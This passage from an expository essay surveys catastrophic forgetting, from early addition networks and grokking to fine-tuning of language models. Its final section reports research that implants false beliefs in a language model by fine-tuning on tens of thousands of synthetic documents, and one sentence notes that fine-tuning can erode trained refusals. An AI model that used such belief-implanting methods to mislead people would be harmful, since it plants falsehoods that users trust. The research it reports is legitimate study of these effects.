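Training on some new examples would have left the old answer unchanged. With the input (1, −1), each step raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other, whatever the target. The old answer is w₁ + w₂, so it stays at 2. Geometrically, the update is at right angles to the old input.

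For networks of any size, we can compare the gradient of the loss on the old examples with the gradient of the loss on the new ones. Multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results gives their dot product. After a small step on the new data:

change in old loss ≈ −learning rate × (old gradient · new gradient)

If the dot product of the gradients on the old and new examples is positive, learning the new examples also lowers the loss on the old ones. If it is negative, the old loss rises, and if it is zero, the old loss hardly changes.

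This formula is approximate, and it fails on the first step of the example. The unit had learned the old example perfectly, so the old gradient was zero and the formula predicted no change, but the old loss rose from 0 to 0.125. The old loss had been at its minimum, and the formula ignores how the loss curves upward around that point. After that step, the old gradient is (−0.5, −0.5) and the new one is (0.5, 0). Their dot product is −0.25, so a small gradient step on either example now raises the loss on the other.

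The way McCloskey and Cohen coded the digits in their network made such conflicts hard to avoid. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 each switch on seven input units, counting the one for "plus", and share six of them. But the answer 4 needs the fifth output unit in the ones column on and the eighth off, while the answer 5 needs the reverse. Teaching the network that 2 + 3 is 5 therefore also pushes its answer to 1 + 3 towards 5, unless something counteracts this.

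### What was left of the ones

Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with 1 + 2 only in the ones set and 2 + 1 only in the twos set, so that each set had 16 sums and none appeared in both. On average, the number of sums in the ones set that the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos set, and to 2.8 after five. They then asked whether the network had really forgotten the sums in the ones set.

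They measured how much faster the network learned something the second time, as the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had done with his own memory in the 1880s. After 40 passes through the twos, they trained the network on a mixture of ones, which it had learned before, and threes, which were new to it. Its accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86% after three passes and 97.5% after five.

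The network did about as well on the threes over those first five passes, so most of the quick recovery must have come from something that helped with any sum, such as having learned how the digits were coded, rather than from a masked rule coming back. Only over a longer stretch of 25 passes did the network make significantly fewer mistakes on the ones than on the threes. The two sets were equally hard for a network trained on both from scratch, so this difference came from the earlier training. But it was modest, and the network still had to relearn most of the ones. French adds that later researchers found cases of more severe forgetting.

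### Keeping the old sums

Hetherington and Seidenberg thought the training schedule was to blame. School exercise sheets mix new problems with old, rather than covering all the ones, then all the twos, and never returning to the ones. The researchers trained another network in five stages, bringing in sums with larger numbers while phasing out the ones. After its last practice on the ones, it had 2,730 trials on other sums and still got 91% of the ones right.

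Psychologists call this rehearsal. It requires either the old examples or a way to produce new ones like them. In 1995 Anthony Robins showed that the network itself can supply substitutes. He gave it random inputs before the new training, recorded its outputs, and mixed these pairs with the new examples. Marek and colleagues similarly had a frozen copy of their language model generate practice problems.

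Other researchers tried to stop old and new examples from using the same units. French's method strengthened the most active hidden units and weakened the rest, so that each example relied on only a few. This reduced forgetting if there weren't too many examples to learn, but such networks tended to be worse at handling new cases. That is a serious drawback for learning rules, because a network generalises by using the same weights for many examples.

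McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, suggested that mammals avoid the problem by having two memory systems. The hippocampus, deep inside the brain, stores a new experience quickly, then repeatedly reinstates it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The neocortex changes only a little each time and can fit the new material in among the old. In their view, the neocortex has to learn slowly to discover what many experiences have in common.

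This would explain why people with damage to the hippocampus can lose their memories of recent months but keep much older ones. Rats show the same pattern over a shorter period. If researchers damaged the hippocampus within a day of an experience, the rats performed at chance when tested on it, but they did much better if the damage came later.

But having a hippocampus doesn't seem to prevent all such losses. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then 8 seconds, then 40 seconds again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time, as if they had kept nothing from the first time. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them rapidly. Unlike McCloskey and Cohen's network, the first group had a good reason to change their expectation, because the food now came at a different time. So a learner can overwrite a rule even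 when it has a good reason to revise it.

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs neither old examples nor a second memory. When the network has finished the old task, the engineer records each weight's value, wᵢ*, and estimates how much the network's answers on that task depend on it. This estimate, Fᵢ, comes from a statistical measure called Fisher information. During training on the new task, she adds a penalty to the loss:

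(λ/2) × the sum over all weights of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The penalty for changing a weight increases with how much that weight mattered for the old task. The number λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the method to train networks on a series of tasks with handwritten digits and on several Atari video games.

The penalty works less well for the unit with two weights. Both weights mattered equally for the old answer, so we can set F₁ and F₂ to 1. The penalty keeps w₂ at 1, and w₁ settles at λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, the old answer is 1.5 instead of 2 and the new answer is 0.5 instead of 0. If λ is 9, the old answer improves to 1.9 but the new one is 0.9. No value of λ makes both answers right. The old answer depends only on the sum of the weights, so it would stay the same if w₁ fell and w₂ rose by the same amount, but the method penalizes each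 weight's change separately. It relies on the old task leaving enough unimportant weights for the network to learn the new one.

### Whether protecting a weight is like having a reason

The penalty has something in common with Quine's account of arithmetic. He thought we hold on to arithmetic because giving it up would force changes almost everywhere else in our beliefs. Elastic weight consolidation similarly penalizes changes to the weights that many of the network's answers depend on. If Quine was right that arithmetic differs from other beliefs only in degree, a strongly protected weight might seem the closest thing in a network to a belief we would give up last.

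But the penalty protects wrong answers as firmly as right ones. Quine's believer at least keeps a sum because it fits with the rest of what she believes and observes, and she could discover that it doesn't fit.

The penalty can also hinder learning something true. In the two-weight example, the new demand was compatible with the old one, but the penalty still kept the unit from meeting it. A pupil who understands why 1 + 3 is 4 doesn't find it harder to accept that 2 + 3 is 5. She can work it out from the first sum, because 2 is one more than 1, so the answer must be one more than 4.

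### A rule or a table

McCloskey and Cohen's network may never have learned a rule that retraining could erase. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, argued that it had only memorised its sums. We say a child can add only if she can add numbers she hasn't practised, and a learner who could really add would have got better at adding one by practising adding two.

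In the original experiment, the network had trained on all 17 add-one problems, so it would have scored 100% on them whether it had stored 17 separate answers or learned to move on to the next number. The quick collapse suggests a table of stored answers but doesn't prove it. Marek and colleagues' language model also collapsed after learning to add three-digit numbers, and a table of those sums would have had hundreds of thousands of entries.

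Ruiz-Garcia tested his idea with a network designed to add binary numbers, which use only the digits 0 and 1. It works from right to left, one column at a time, as we do on paper. In each column it takes the two digits and the carry from the previous column, then produces a digit to write down and a digit to carry. The inputs have eight combinations, each with two outputs, so the network has only 16 numbers to learn. It uses the same 16 for every column of every sum.

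He trained the network on the ones for 2,000 steps and then on the twos for another 2,000. Its loss on both sets fell during the first stage and kept falling during the second, so training on the twos also made it better at the ones. In another experiment he trained it on 200 random sums, one after another, for 50 steps each. Its performance on other sums got worse at first, but began to improve steadily after about eight sums.

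Even so, the network that trained on the ones and twos never learned what to do with two 1s and a carried 1, because no sum in either set requires this. The sum 3 + 3 does, so the network could not have relied on what it had learned to get that right. Ruiz-Garcia had also built in working by columns and carrying, which is most of what a child has to learn about addition, and left the network to fill in a table with eight rows.

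*Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports a similar contrast in networks that learn an adjustable curve for each connection instead of a single weight. The researchers taught them five sets of sums in turn, from the ones to the fives. With binary numbers, the networks forgot almost nothing, and learning the ones was enough to get the later sets right. With decimal numbers, learning the ones didn't teach them the other sets, and training on each new set made them worse at the earlier ones, especially the oldest. The sums were equally true in both notations, so their truth can't explain the difference in forgetting.

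### Addition on a clock

Networks can also discover a general procedure that nobody built in. The best-studied example is modular addition, which works like a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37 because the count returns to 0 after 112. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a single operation produces them all.

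Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks on part of this table and tested them on the rest. Networks trained on 30% to 50% of the entries soon got all their training sums right but did badly on the others. Much later in training, they became almost perfect on the others too, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

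The researchers then worked out what one of these networks was doing. It had placed the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives the formula that the network computes for each possible answer c to the sum a + b:

cos(ω(a + b − c))

Here ω is the angle between one number and the next. The cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer. On a clock with seven hours, for example, ω is a seventh of a turn. For 5 + 4, the answer 2 gives an angle of 9 − 2 = 7 sevenths of a turn, which is a full turn, so the cosine is 1. For the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, the cosine is 0.62.

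With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, so the right answer is hard to pick out. The networks add up scores from several circles, each with a different spacing. An answer that is nearly right on one circle is usually further off on another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers found between three and eight spacings in networks of this kind, and that different training settings can produce different circuits.

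These networks can add, at least on a clock, by the standard Ruiz-Garcia proposed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The network has found a pattern that explains why all the entries in the table belong together. A mathematician could use the circle to prove that the procedure always works, since going round 113 places brings us back to the start. But carrying out the procedure doesn't require the proof, just as a pupil can do long division for years without knowing why it works.

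### Whether a procedure lasts longer than a table

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma and colleagues (2023) found that whether a network keeps a general procedure for addition depends on how many sums it is still trained on, even though every correct sum supports the procedure. They took networks that had grokked addition on the 113-hour clock and continued training them on a smaller part of the table. Below a critical number of examples, the networks lost the general procedure and went back to memorising, which the researchers called ungrokking.

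Their explanation relies on weight decay, a common training method that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions that need smaller ones. A memorised table needs larger weights as the number of entries grows, while the general procedure needs the same weights however many sums it covers. If the network has to get only a few sums right, the table needs smaller weights than the procedure. The network lost the procedure even though all the sums in the later training were correct and the procedure gave the right answer to every one of them.

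A network's procedure can keep changing even when it trains on the same data. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), three networks grokked addition on a 53-hour clock after about 800 passes through the data. With further training under weight decay, networks like these kept adding rotations to the ones they already used.

Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, found signs that grokking can protect what a network has learned, although they worked with images and language instead of sums. They used several methods to make trained networks lose chosen examples. Networks trained past grokking lost these examples more readily than networks stopped earlier, and performed 10% to 20% better on the remaining data. The gradients for the examples to lose and the examples to keep were also less aligned, so a step that affected one set had less effect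 on the other.

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) suggests that a network that has grokked several kinds of clock arithmetic might be able to learn another by changing only its final layer, but the researchers didn't test this. None of these experiments directly compares a grokked procedure with memorised answers when a network moves on to a new task. To do that, someone could teach multiplication to two networks that get all their training sums right, one that has grokked and one that hasn't yet, then compare how many of the original sums each still gets right and how quickly it relearns the others.

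*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on clock addition with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.4% of sums right. The researchers measured the angles that these networks had assigned to the numbers and used them to build idealised networks, which got 95.8% right. Much of the correct procedure was therefore present in the failing networks, although the researchers supplied some of it themselves, since they knew what an ideal version should look like.

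The wrong labels had no pattern, so the networks had no other general rule to learn from them. If every label had been exactly one too high, the same circles would have fitted the false sums perfectly. A network that had already grokked addition would only have had to rotate its answers by one place, and it would then have been wrong about every sum. The false table would also have looked orderly, because renaming each number as the next one round the clock turns it into the ordinary addition table.

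## Language models fine-tuned on new tasks: what is forgotten and what is only hidden

Fine-tuning a language model on legal questions is roughly like what McCloskey and Cohen did when they trained their network on the ones addition facts and then on the twos. The legal questions don't contradict what the model learned earlier about arithmetic or Spanish, so if it gets worse at one of them, the new training has either overwritten the earlier ability or masked it.

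### How much models lose

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models, ranging from 4 billion to 80 billion weights, on legal and medical material and tested their general abilities before and afterwards. They compared instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers) and preference tuning (training that makes the better of two answers to the same request more probable). Under matched conditions, instruction tuning lowered the general scores by an average of 12.7%, and preference tuning by less than 3%.

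The losses varied widely across models and tests. After instruction tuning on legal material, Google's Gemma models scored 11.3% lower on knowledge and skills, and Meta's Llama models 4.3% lower. On tests in several languages, the Llama models scored as much as 29.4% lower. Alibaba's Qwen models were steadier, but after legal training the largest scored 16.4% lower on the multilingual tests and 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test, so the standard test alone would not have revealed the loss.

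Some of these changes aren't forgetting in the ordinary sense, though Thede and colleagues count any harmful drift as forgetting. The Llama and Gemma models' answers became more than a third shorter, but the models may still be able to write long ones. Thede and colleagues found that preference tuning after instruction tuning could reverse some of the damage, such as the Llama models' decline in instruction following, which shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Most of that ability may have been there all along, or the second round of training may have taught it again.

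Averages can also hide losses. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before and after fine-tuning may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on base models produced low to moderate forgetting overall, and moderate to large gains in maths and logic. Counts like these need a correction for guessing, because a model that guesses both times on a four-option question has a 3 in 16 chance of going from right to wrong.

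Two studies differ on whether larger models forget less. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. Marek and colleagues found that larger models do forget less, but they compared models that they had trained themselves to the same loss. A larger model reaches a given loss after training on less text, so it has more unused capacity when fine-tuning begins. Published models of different sizes also differ in how long and on what data their developers trained them, which could easily obscure an effect of size.

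Capacity does limit how much a model can retain, though. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold at most about 3 megabytes. They trained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, then continued training it on Spanish alone, with a penalty for changing its earlier predictions. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on only 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. So when a model is nearly full, some of what it loses must be overwritten rather than hidden.

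### Trying to bring an ability back

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for lost abilities in small networks whose training they controlled completely. They trained a network to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, nearly always the letter A. They then fine-tuned it to count Bs in strings that always had exactly one more B than A, so it could answer correctly by counting the As and adding one. Afterwards it did badly at counting As, as if it had lost the ability.

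Tests suggested that the network had kept its old procedure for counting As. A probe could still read the number of As from the network's internal activity. When Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 of its units, the network counted As accurately again and got worse at counting Bs. Deleting a few units could hardly have taught it to count As, so the old procedure must have survived underneath a small addition, which they called a wrapper. Similarly, the two-weight network in the first section gave the right answer again as soon as someone reset its second weight.

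For the third test, they trained the network to count As again, which took about 3,000 steps. A comparison network that had learned to count Bs but never As needed about 4,500 steps, and reached full accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates. The first network's advantage was therefore real but modest. Networks that had practised counting Bs more often before fine-tuning recovered the ability to count As within 100 to 1,000 steps.

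The same researchers trained language models on simple children's stories, some of which had a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Finally they trained the models on twists again, alongside a model that had never seen one. This is how often one of the fine-tuned models and the comparison model produced a story that an automatic classifier judged to have a twist:

| Steps of training on twists | Learned twists, then trained out of them | Never saw a twist before |
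|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

If fine-tuning had erased the ability, the two columns should have risen together. The percentages are rough. Nearly all the figures Jain and colleagues report are close to a multiple of 1/16, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories. But the models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached, which also suggests that the ability was not erased.

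Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a cleaner test, using facts that a model could not have picked up anywhere else:

1. They invented 200,000 people, gave each a birthday, a birth city and four other attributes, and trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them.
2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, until it got almost all of them right.
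3. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about 20,000 people who were new to it. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.
4. At various points along the way they took a copy of the model, trained it once through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half.

Practising half of the old questions could hardly reveal the answers to the other half, since one person's birthday can't be worked out from another's. A model that had truly lost the facts would have scored close to zero on that other half. The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. By the end of the training on new people, the model got about 20% of the old questions right without practice, but a copy that had practised half of them got 96% of the rest. So it had really lost only about four of the 80 points it seemed to have lost. If anything, this understates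 the recovery, because the 96% required the whole answer to be correct and the 20% only its first token.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the early steps had undone "task alignment", their term for the model's ability to apply what it has stored to a particular kind of question. They found that those steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier training on questions had. Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed during the new training raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while none of the other methods they tried got above 22%.

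Their test works for facts but would be much weaker evidence about a rule. If a model stopped being able to add, and someone trained it on half of all two-digit sums, it might get the other half right because it had just learned to add from scratch. For a rule, the experimenter also needs a comparison with a model that never had it, as Jain and colleagues provided. The ability is truly lost if the model that once had it relearns it no faster than a model that never did but has the same general background.

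### Forgetting that reverses itself

An even better test would restore the old answers without further practice on them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found two ways to do this. They also used invented people, but sorted the possible answers into two groups at random. People in set A had answers only from the first group, and people in set B only from the second. They trained a model on both sets and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second group. The model soon stopped answering correctly about the people in A. As this fine-tuning continued, many of the right answers came back, although the model never saw A again. The number of right answers then slowly declined and did not recover.

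Suppose, as an invented example, that the model scores each possible home town and answers with the highest-scoring one. For one person in A, Boston scores 5, Chicago 3, Lyon 2 and Turin 1, and Boston is correct. The new people all come from Lyon, Turin and other towns in the second group, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to raise that whole group's scores for everyone. If they rise by 4, Lyon scores 6 and becomes the model's answer. But Boston still scores 2 more than Chicago, so what the model learned about this person is intact, and subtracting 4 from the second group restores the right answer. If training had instead lowered Boston to 2, Chicago would score highest after the same subtraction, and the fact would be lost.

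Palit and colleagues measured the average change in the scores for A and subtracted it. This removed the sudden collapse and left only the slow decline, so masking caused the collapse and overwriting caused the decline. They also explained why masking can go away without intervention. Language models rescale their internal activity to a fixed size, so a large shift shared by everyone shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. This doesn't hurt the new answers at first, because the model hasn't learned the new people yet. Once it has learned them individually, the shared shift interferes with the new answers, and further training reduces it.

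The researchers then fine-tuned a real language model, OLMo 2, with a billion weights, on invented people with random employers and home towns, and tracked facts it already knew. Its recall of the old facts dropped, recovered and then declined, as before. When they used real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know, recall of the old facts never recovered by itself. A car's name suggests that its maker is a car company, so the shared shift stayed useful and training didn't undo it. Yet most of the old facts had survived here too. The researchers got most of the old answers back by removing the single largest direction from the change in each table of weights. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

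This is strong evidence of masking, because Palit and colleagues chose which direction to remove without using the old facts, so removing it could not have taught the model those facts. But they tried this edit on only one real model, and it also made that model worse at the new facts.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced forgetting in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters to the output weights for tokens that never occur in the new data. The usual loss encourages this damage because each training step makes the correct next token more probable at the expense of all the others, so training only ever lowers the probability of a token that is never correct. Editing these weights after training recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost, but a change to the training itself prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was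 stable.

The other 95% may not have been overwritten. Although a successful repair shows that the ability was still there, a repair can fail because it was the wrong one. Han and colleagues' models might have done much better after a little practice on the old material, as Zheng and colleagues' did.

If a model loses its arithmetic after fine-tuning on legal questions, that doesn't show it never knew the rules of arithmetic. A critic who thinks that retrainable systems don't know their rules might regard the loss as her best evidence, since a model that had a reason for its arithmetic would, on her view, have kept it. But the arithmetic may only be masked. A woman who has lived in Paris for twenty years may try to recall an English word and think only of the French one, and nobody would conclude that she never knew the English word. If the arithmetic really has gone, the loss is like the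 geometer's loss of her theorem after her stroke.

### Why the kind of training matters

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on maths, chemistry or the use of software tools, then tested it on six sets of questions unrelated to the new task. They tried dozens of settings for each method and kept those with the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on the unrelated questions hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. Those scores fell with supervised fine-tuning, and in maths even a small gain on the new task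 came with a sharp drop.

Shenfeld and colleagues explained the difference with a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Suppose that a question can only be answered "yes" or "no", and that the model says "yes" with probability p before fine-tuning and q afterwards. The divergence of the new model from the old one is:

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

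If nothing changes, the logarithms are zero and so is the divergence. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the divergence is 0.09, and if it falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the divergence is 1.36. With more than two possible answers, the formula has one term for each.

The researchers averaged this KL divergence over questions from the new task only, and found that it predicted how much the model would forget of the old ones. The clearest evidence came from a small network that had learned to sort pictures of clothes and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They fine-tuned it further on the digits and tested it on the clothes. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, where the divergence and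 the forgetting were both harder to measure, the divergence accounted for 71%.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because it starts from what the model already does. Suppose a question has two right answers, and the model gives the first with probability 0.6, the second with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. Training that discards the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in the same proportion raises their probabilities to 6/7 and 1/7. If the model instead learns from a teacher who always gives the second answer, the probabilities become 0 and 1. Either way the model is now always right, but the divergence is 0.36 when training only discards wrong answers and 2.30 when the model copies the teacher.

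These two figures use the new probabilities as p and the old ones as q. If these were swapped, both figures would be infinite, because the old model sometimes gave an answer that the new ones never give. Shenfeld and colleagues also used the new probabilities as p when they proved, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning finds the perfectly accurate model closest to the starting point. In their experiment with digits and clothes, this version predicted forgetting almost as well as the swapped one, accounting for 93% of the variation.

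If forgetting depends on how far training shifts the model's outputs on the new task, supervised fine-tuning should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning when its examples stay close to what the model already produces. The researchers tested this by finding, for each picture of a digit, the correct labels that would require the smallest shift. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They don't know why a larger shift on the new task does more damage to old abilities, and they didn't test the largest models.

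*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) disputes the idea that a model must learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting. The study fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to use software tools with ordinary supervised training, and compared an aggressive setting with one that used a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples. The gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old ones. In another comparison, using a Llama model, gentle supervised training did as well as reinforcement learning on the new task and barely lowered performance on the old ones.

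The two groups disagree most directly about chemistry. Shenfeld and colleagues reported that Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all had to forget a great deal to reach high accuracy by supervised fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues used questions from the same collection and a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, but their supervised training gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on the old tasks. The groups measured old abilities with somewhat different tests, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The earlier comparison seems to have made supervised training look worse than it has to be.

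Learning from the model's own answers still had some advantage. Joshi and colleagues also tried a method in which the model writes its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that is given the correct ones. On questions from the American bar exam, this method gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while supervised training gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates. These results don't refute the link with KL divergence, because taking small training steps may be another way to stay close to the original model.

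Joshi and colleagues also noticed that most of the losses were on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or a worked solution. Its scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed. This would make sense if much of the knowledge had survived but the model had become worse at producing it in the required form. They suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to check this.

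### A pull back towards earlier training

Fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned before, but *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that pretraining does more to weaken what the model learns in fine-tuning. Pretraining uses vastly more data, and in the paper's view a fine-tuned model tends to return towards its pretrained behaviour when trained further.

They make this precise with a theorem about a model that has learned from a large dataset and a small one, and then receives a little training on something else. According to the theorem, the model's predictions on each of the first two datasets get worse in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning data, its predictions on the fine-tuning data should worsen a thousand times more than its predictions on the pretraining data. They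 compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull acts on both and the stiffer one stretches less.

Ji and colleagues trained models to write favourably by fine-tuning them on between 1,000 and 10,000 favourable film reviews, then fine-tuned them on a smaller number of hostile ones. The models that had seen the most favourable reviews changed fastest and ended up writing the least favourably. The drop was steep at first and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a return to the pretrained state. It was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained refusals of harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless.

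In a second experiment, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions to imitate earlier ones and earlier versions to imitate later ones. Imitating an earlier version was easier, with a lower loss in every comparison, although the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 for one model).

These results support the direction of the effect, but they don't test the exact proportion. The theorem treats the model as if it had learned from all the datasets together. In practice training happens in stages, and the size of an earlier dataset can matter only through its effect on the weights. Thede and colleagues' results fit the theory only in part. Habits such as the length and layout of answers, which developers usually shape after pretraining, changed a great deal. But so did performance in other languages, which comes largely from pretraining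 and should have been among the last things to change.

### Whether a mass of data is like a reason

If Ji and colleagues are right that a rule with more data behind it is harder to dislodge, one could argue that a large amount of data does for a network what a reason does for a person. The argument has some merit for an inductive learner. An ornithologist who has seen 10,000 black ravens should worry less about one doubtful report of a white raven than an ornithologist who has seen ten. Some of the children who went on believing that clay keeps its weight may have relied on long experience in the same way.

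But the ornithologist's ravens are separate pieces of evidence, and training examples may not be. If a thousand websites copy a sentence from one careless author, it counts a thousand times in the loss, though the copies add no evidence that it is true. Training a network on all of them is like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. The repetition protects a sentence against retraining just as well when the sentence is wrong.

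A proof also protects every case of a rule equally, whereas the number of training examples varies from one sum to the next. The sum 2 + 2 = 4 must occur very often in pretraining, while 4,817 + 2,395 = 7,212 may not occur at all, yet both are equally necessary. If only the number of examples protected a model's answers, retraining could easily change its answer to the second sum but not to the first.

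People show this effect too. The boy in James Fitzjames Stephen's essay was surer of twice two than of seven times nine, presumably because he had heard it more often. But a boy who understands multiplication can work out seven times nine if he forgets it, because ten sevens are 70 and nine sevens are one seven less, or 63. He can do this without new examples, whereas the models that Jain, Zheng, Palit and their colleagues studied recovered their old answers only after someone trained them further or edited their internals.

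## Language models trained to assert what they held to be false

Fine-tuning a model on legal questions gives it no evidence that its arithmetic is wrong. Training it on documents that contradict its arithmetic would be more like what Smedslund did when he secretly removed some clay. Researchers say a model has an implanted belief when they have got it to assert a claim by training it, prompting it or editing its weights. Such a model may or may not believe the claim in any fuller sense, and two recent experiments tested whether it does.

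### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims and measured how closely each came to resemble ordinary knowledge. They sorted the claims into four levels of plausibility:

| Level | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
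| Earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, not the square |

The five claims about later events contradicted nothing the model had learned, so only the other 19 test whether training can displace something.

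One of the egregious claims is mathematical: basic sums such as 2 + 2 have different answers in different places, and π fluctuates between 3.14 and 3.17. This is stranger than the world James Fitzjames Stephen imagined, where people always counted five, because here the answer varies. The claim also undermines itself, because π can rise from 3.14 to 3.17 only if 3.17 is more than 3.14 wherever it is measured. Slocum and colleagues mostly discuss the results for egregious claims as a group and don't single this one out.

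A second claim, an invented "Universal Convergence Theorem", is arguably mathematical too. It states that all neural networks with at least 10,000 weights end up with equivalent solutions, whatever random weights they start from. A false theorem is necessarily false, but this one sounds reasonable, and the researchers classed it as subtle. They classed the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F as egregious, though it could easily have been true. Their levels therefore reflect how obvious a falsehood is, which has little to do with whether the truth it replaces is necessary.

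They compared three ways of implanting a claim. One was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation, chosen from 20 that another AI model wrote. Another was a direct edit to the weights that links a subject to a new object, for example linking the best temperature for baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F.

The most successful method was fine-tuning on synthetic documents. For each claim, the researchers started from a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. A language model then wrote and revised 40,000 documents from that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, for a total of about 20 million tokens per claim. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts, because otherwise the trained model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. In most experiments they implanted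 one claim at a time in Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights.

### Using a claim and defending it

A model might repeat a claim when asked about it and ignore it the rest of the time. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the claim about cakes, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth.

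Models trained on synthetic documents used the documents' claims in all these kinds of task, though less reliably when the claim was egregious. The false law of gravity affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models given a persuasive instruction did about as well. Direct editing mostly failed, because it tended to change one consequence of a claim and leave the others unchanged.

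The researchers tested whether trained and prompted models would keep asserting the false claims under pressure. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while trained models generally kept the plausible claims and gave up only some of the egregious ones.

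59% of Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, but a model trained on documents to the contrary wrote that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers then told it that a different model with false beliefs had written this answer, and asked what was wrong. It quibbled about the resulting abortion ban but repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model found the error at once.

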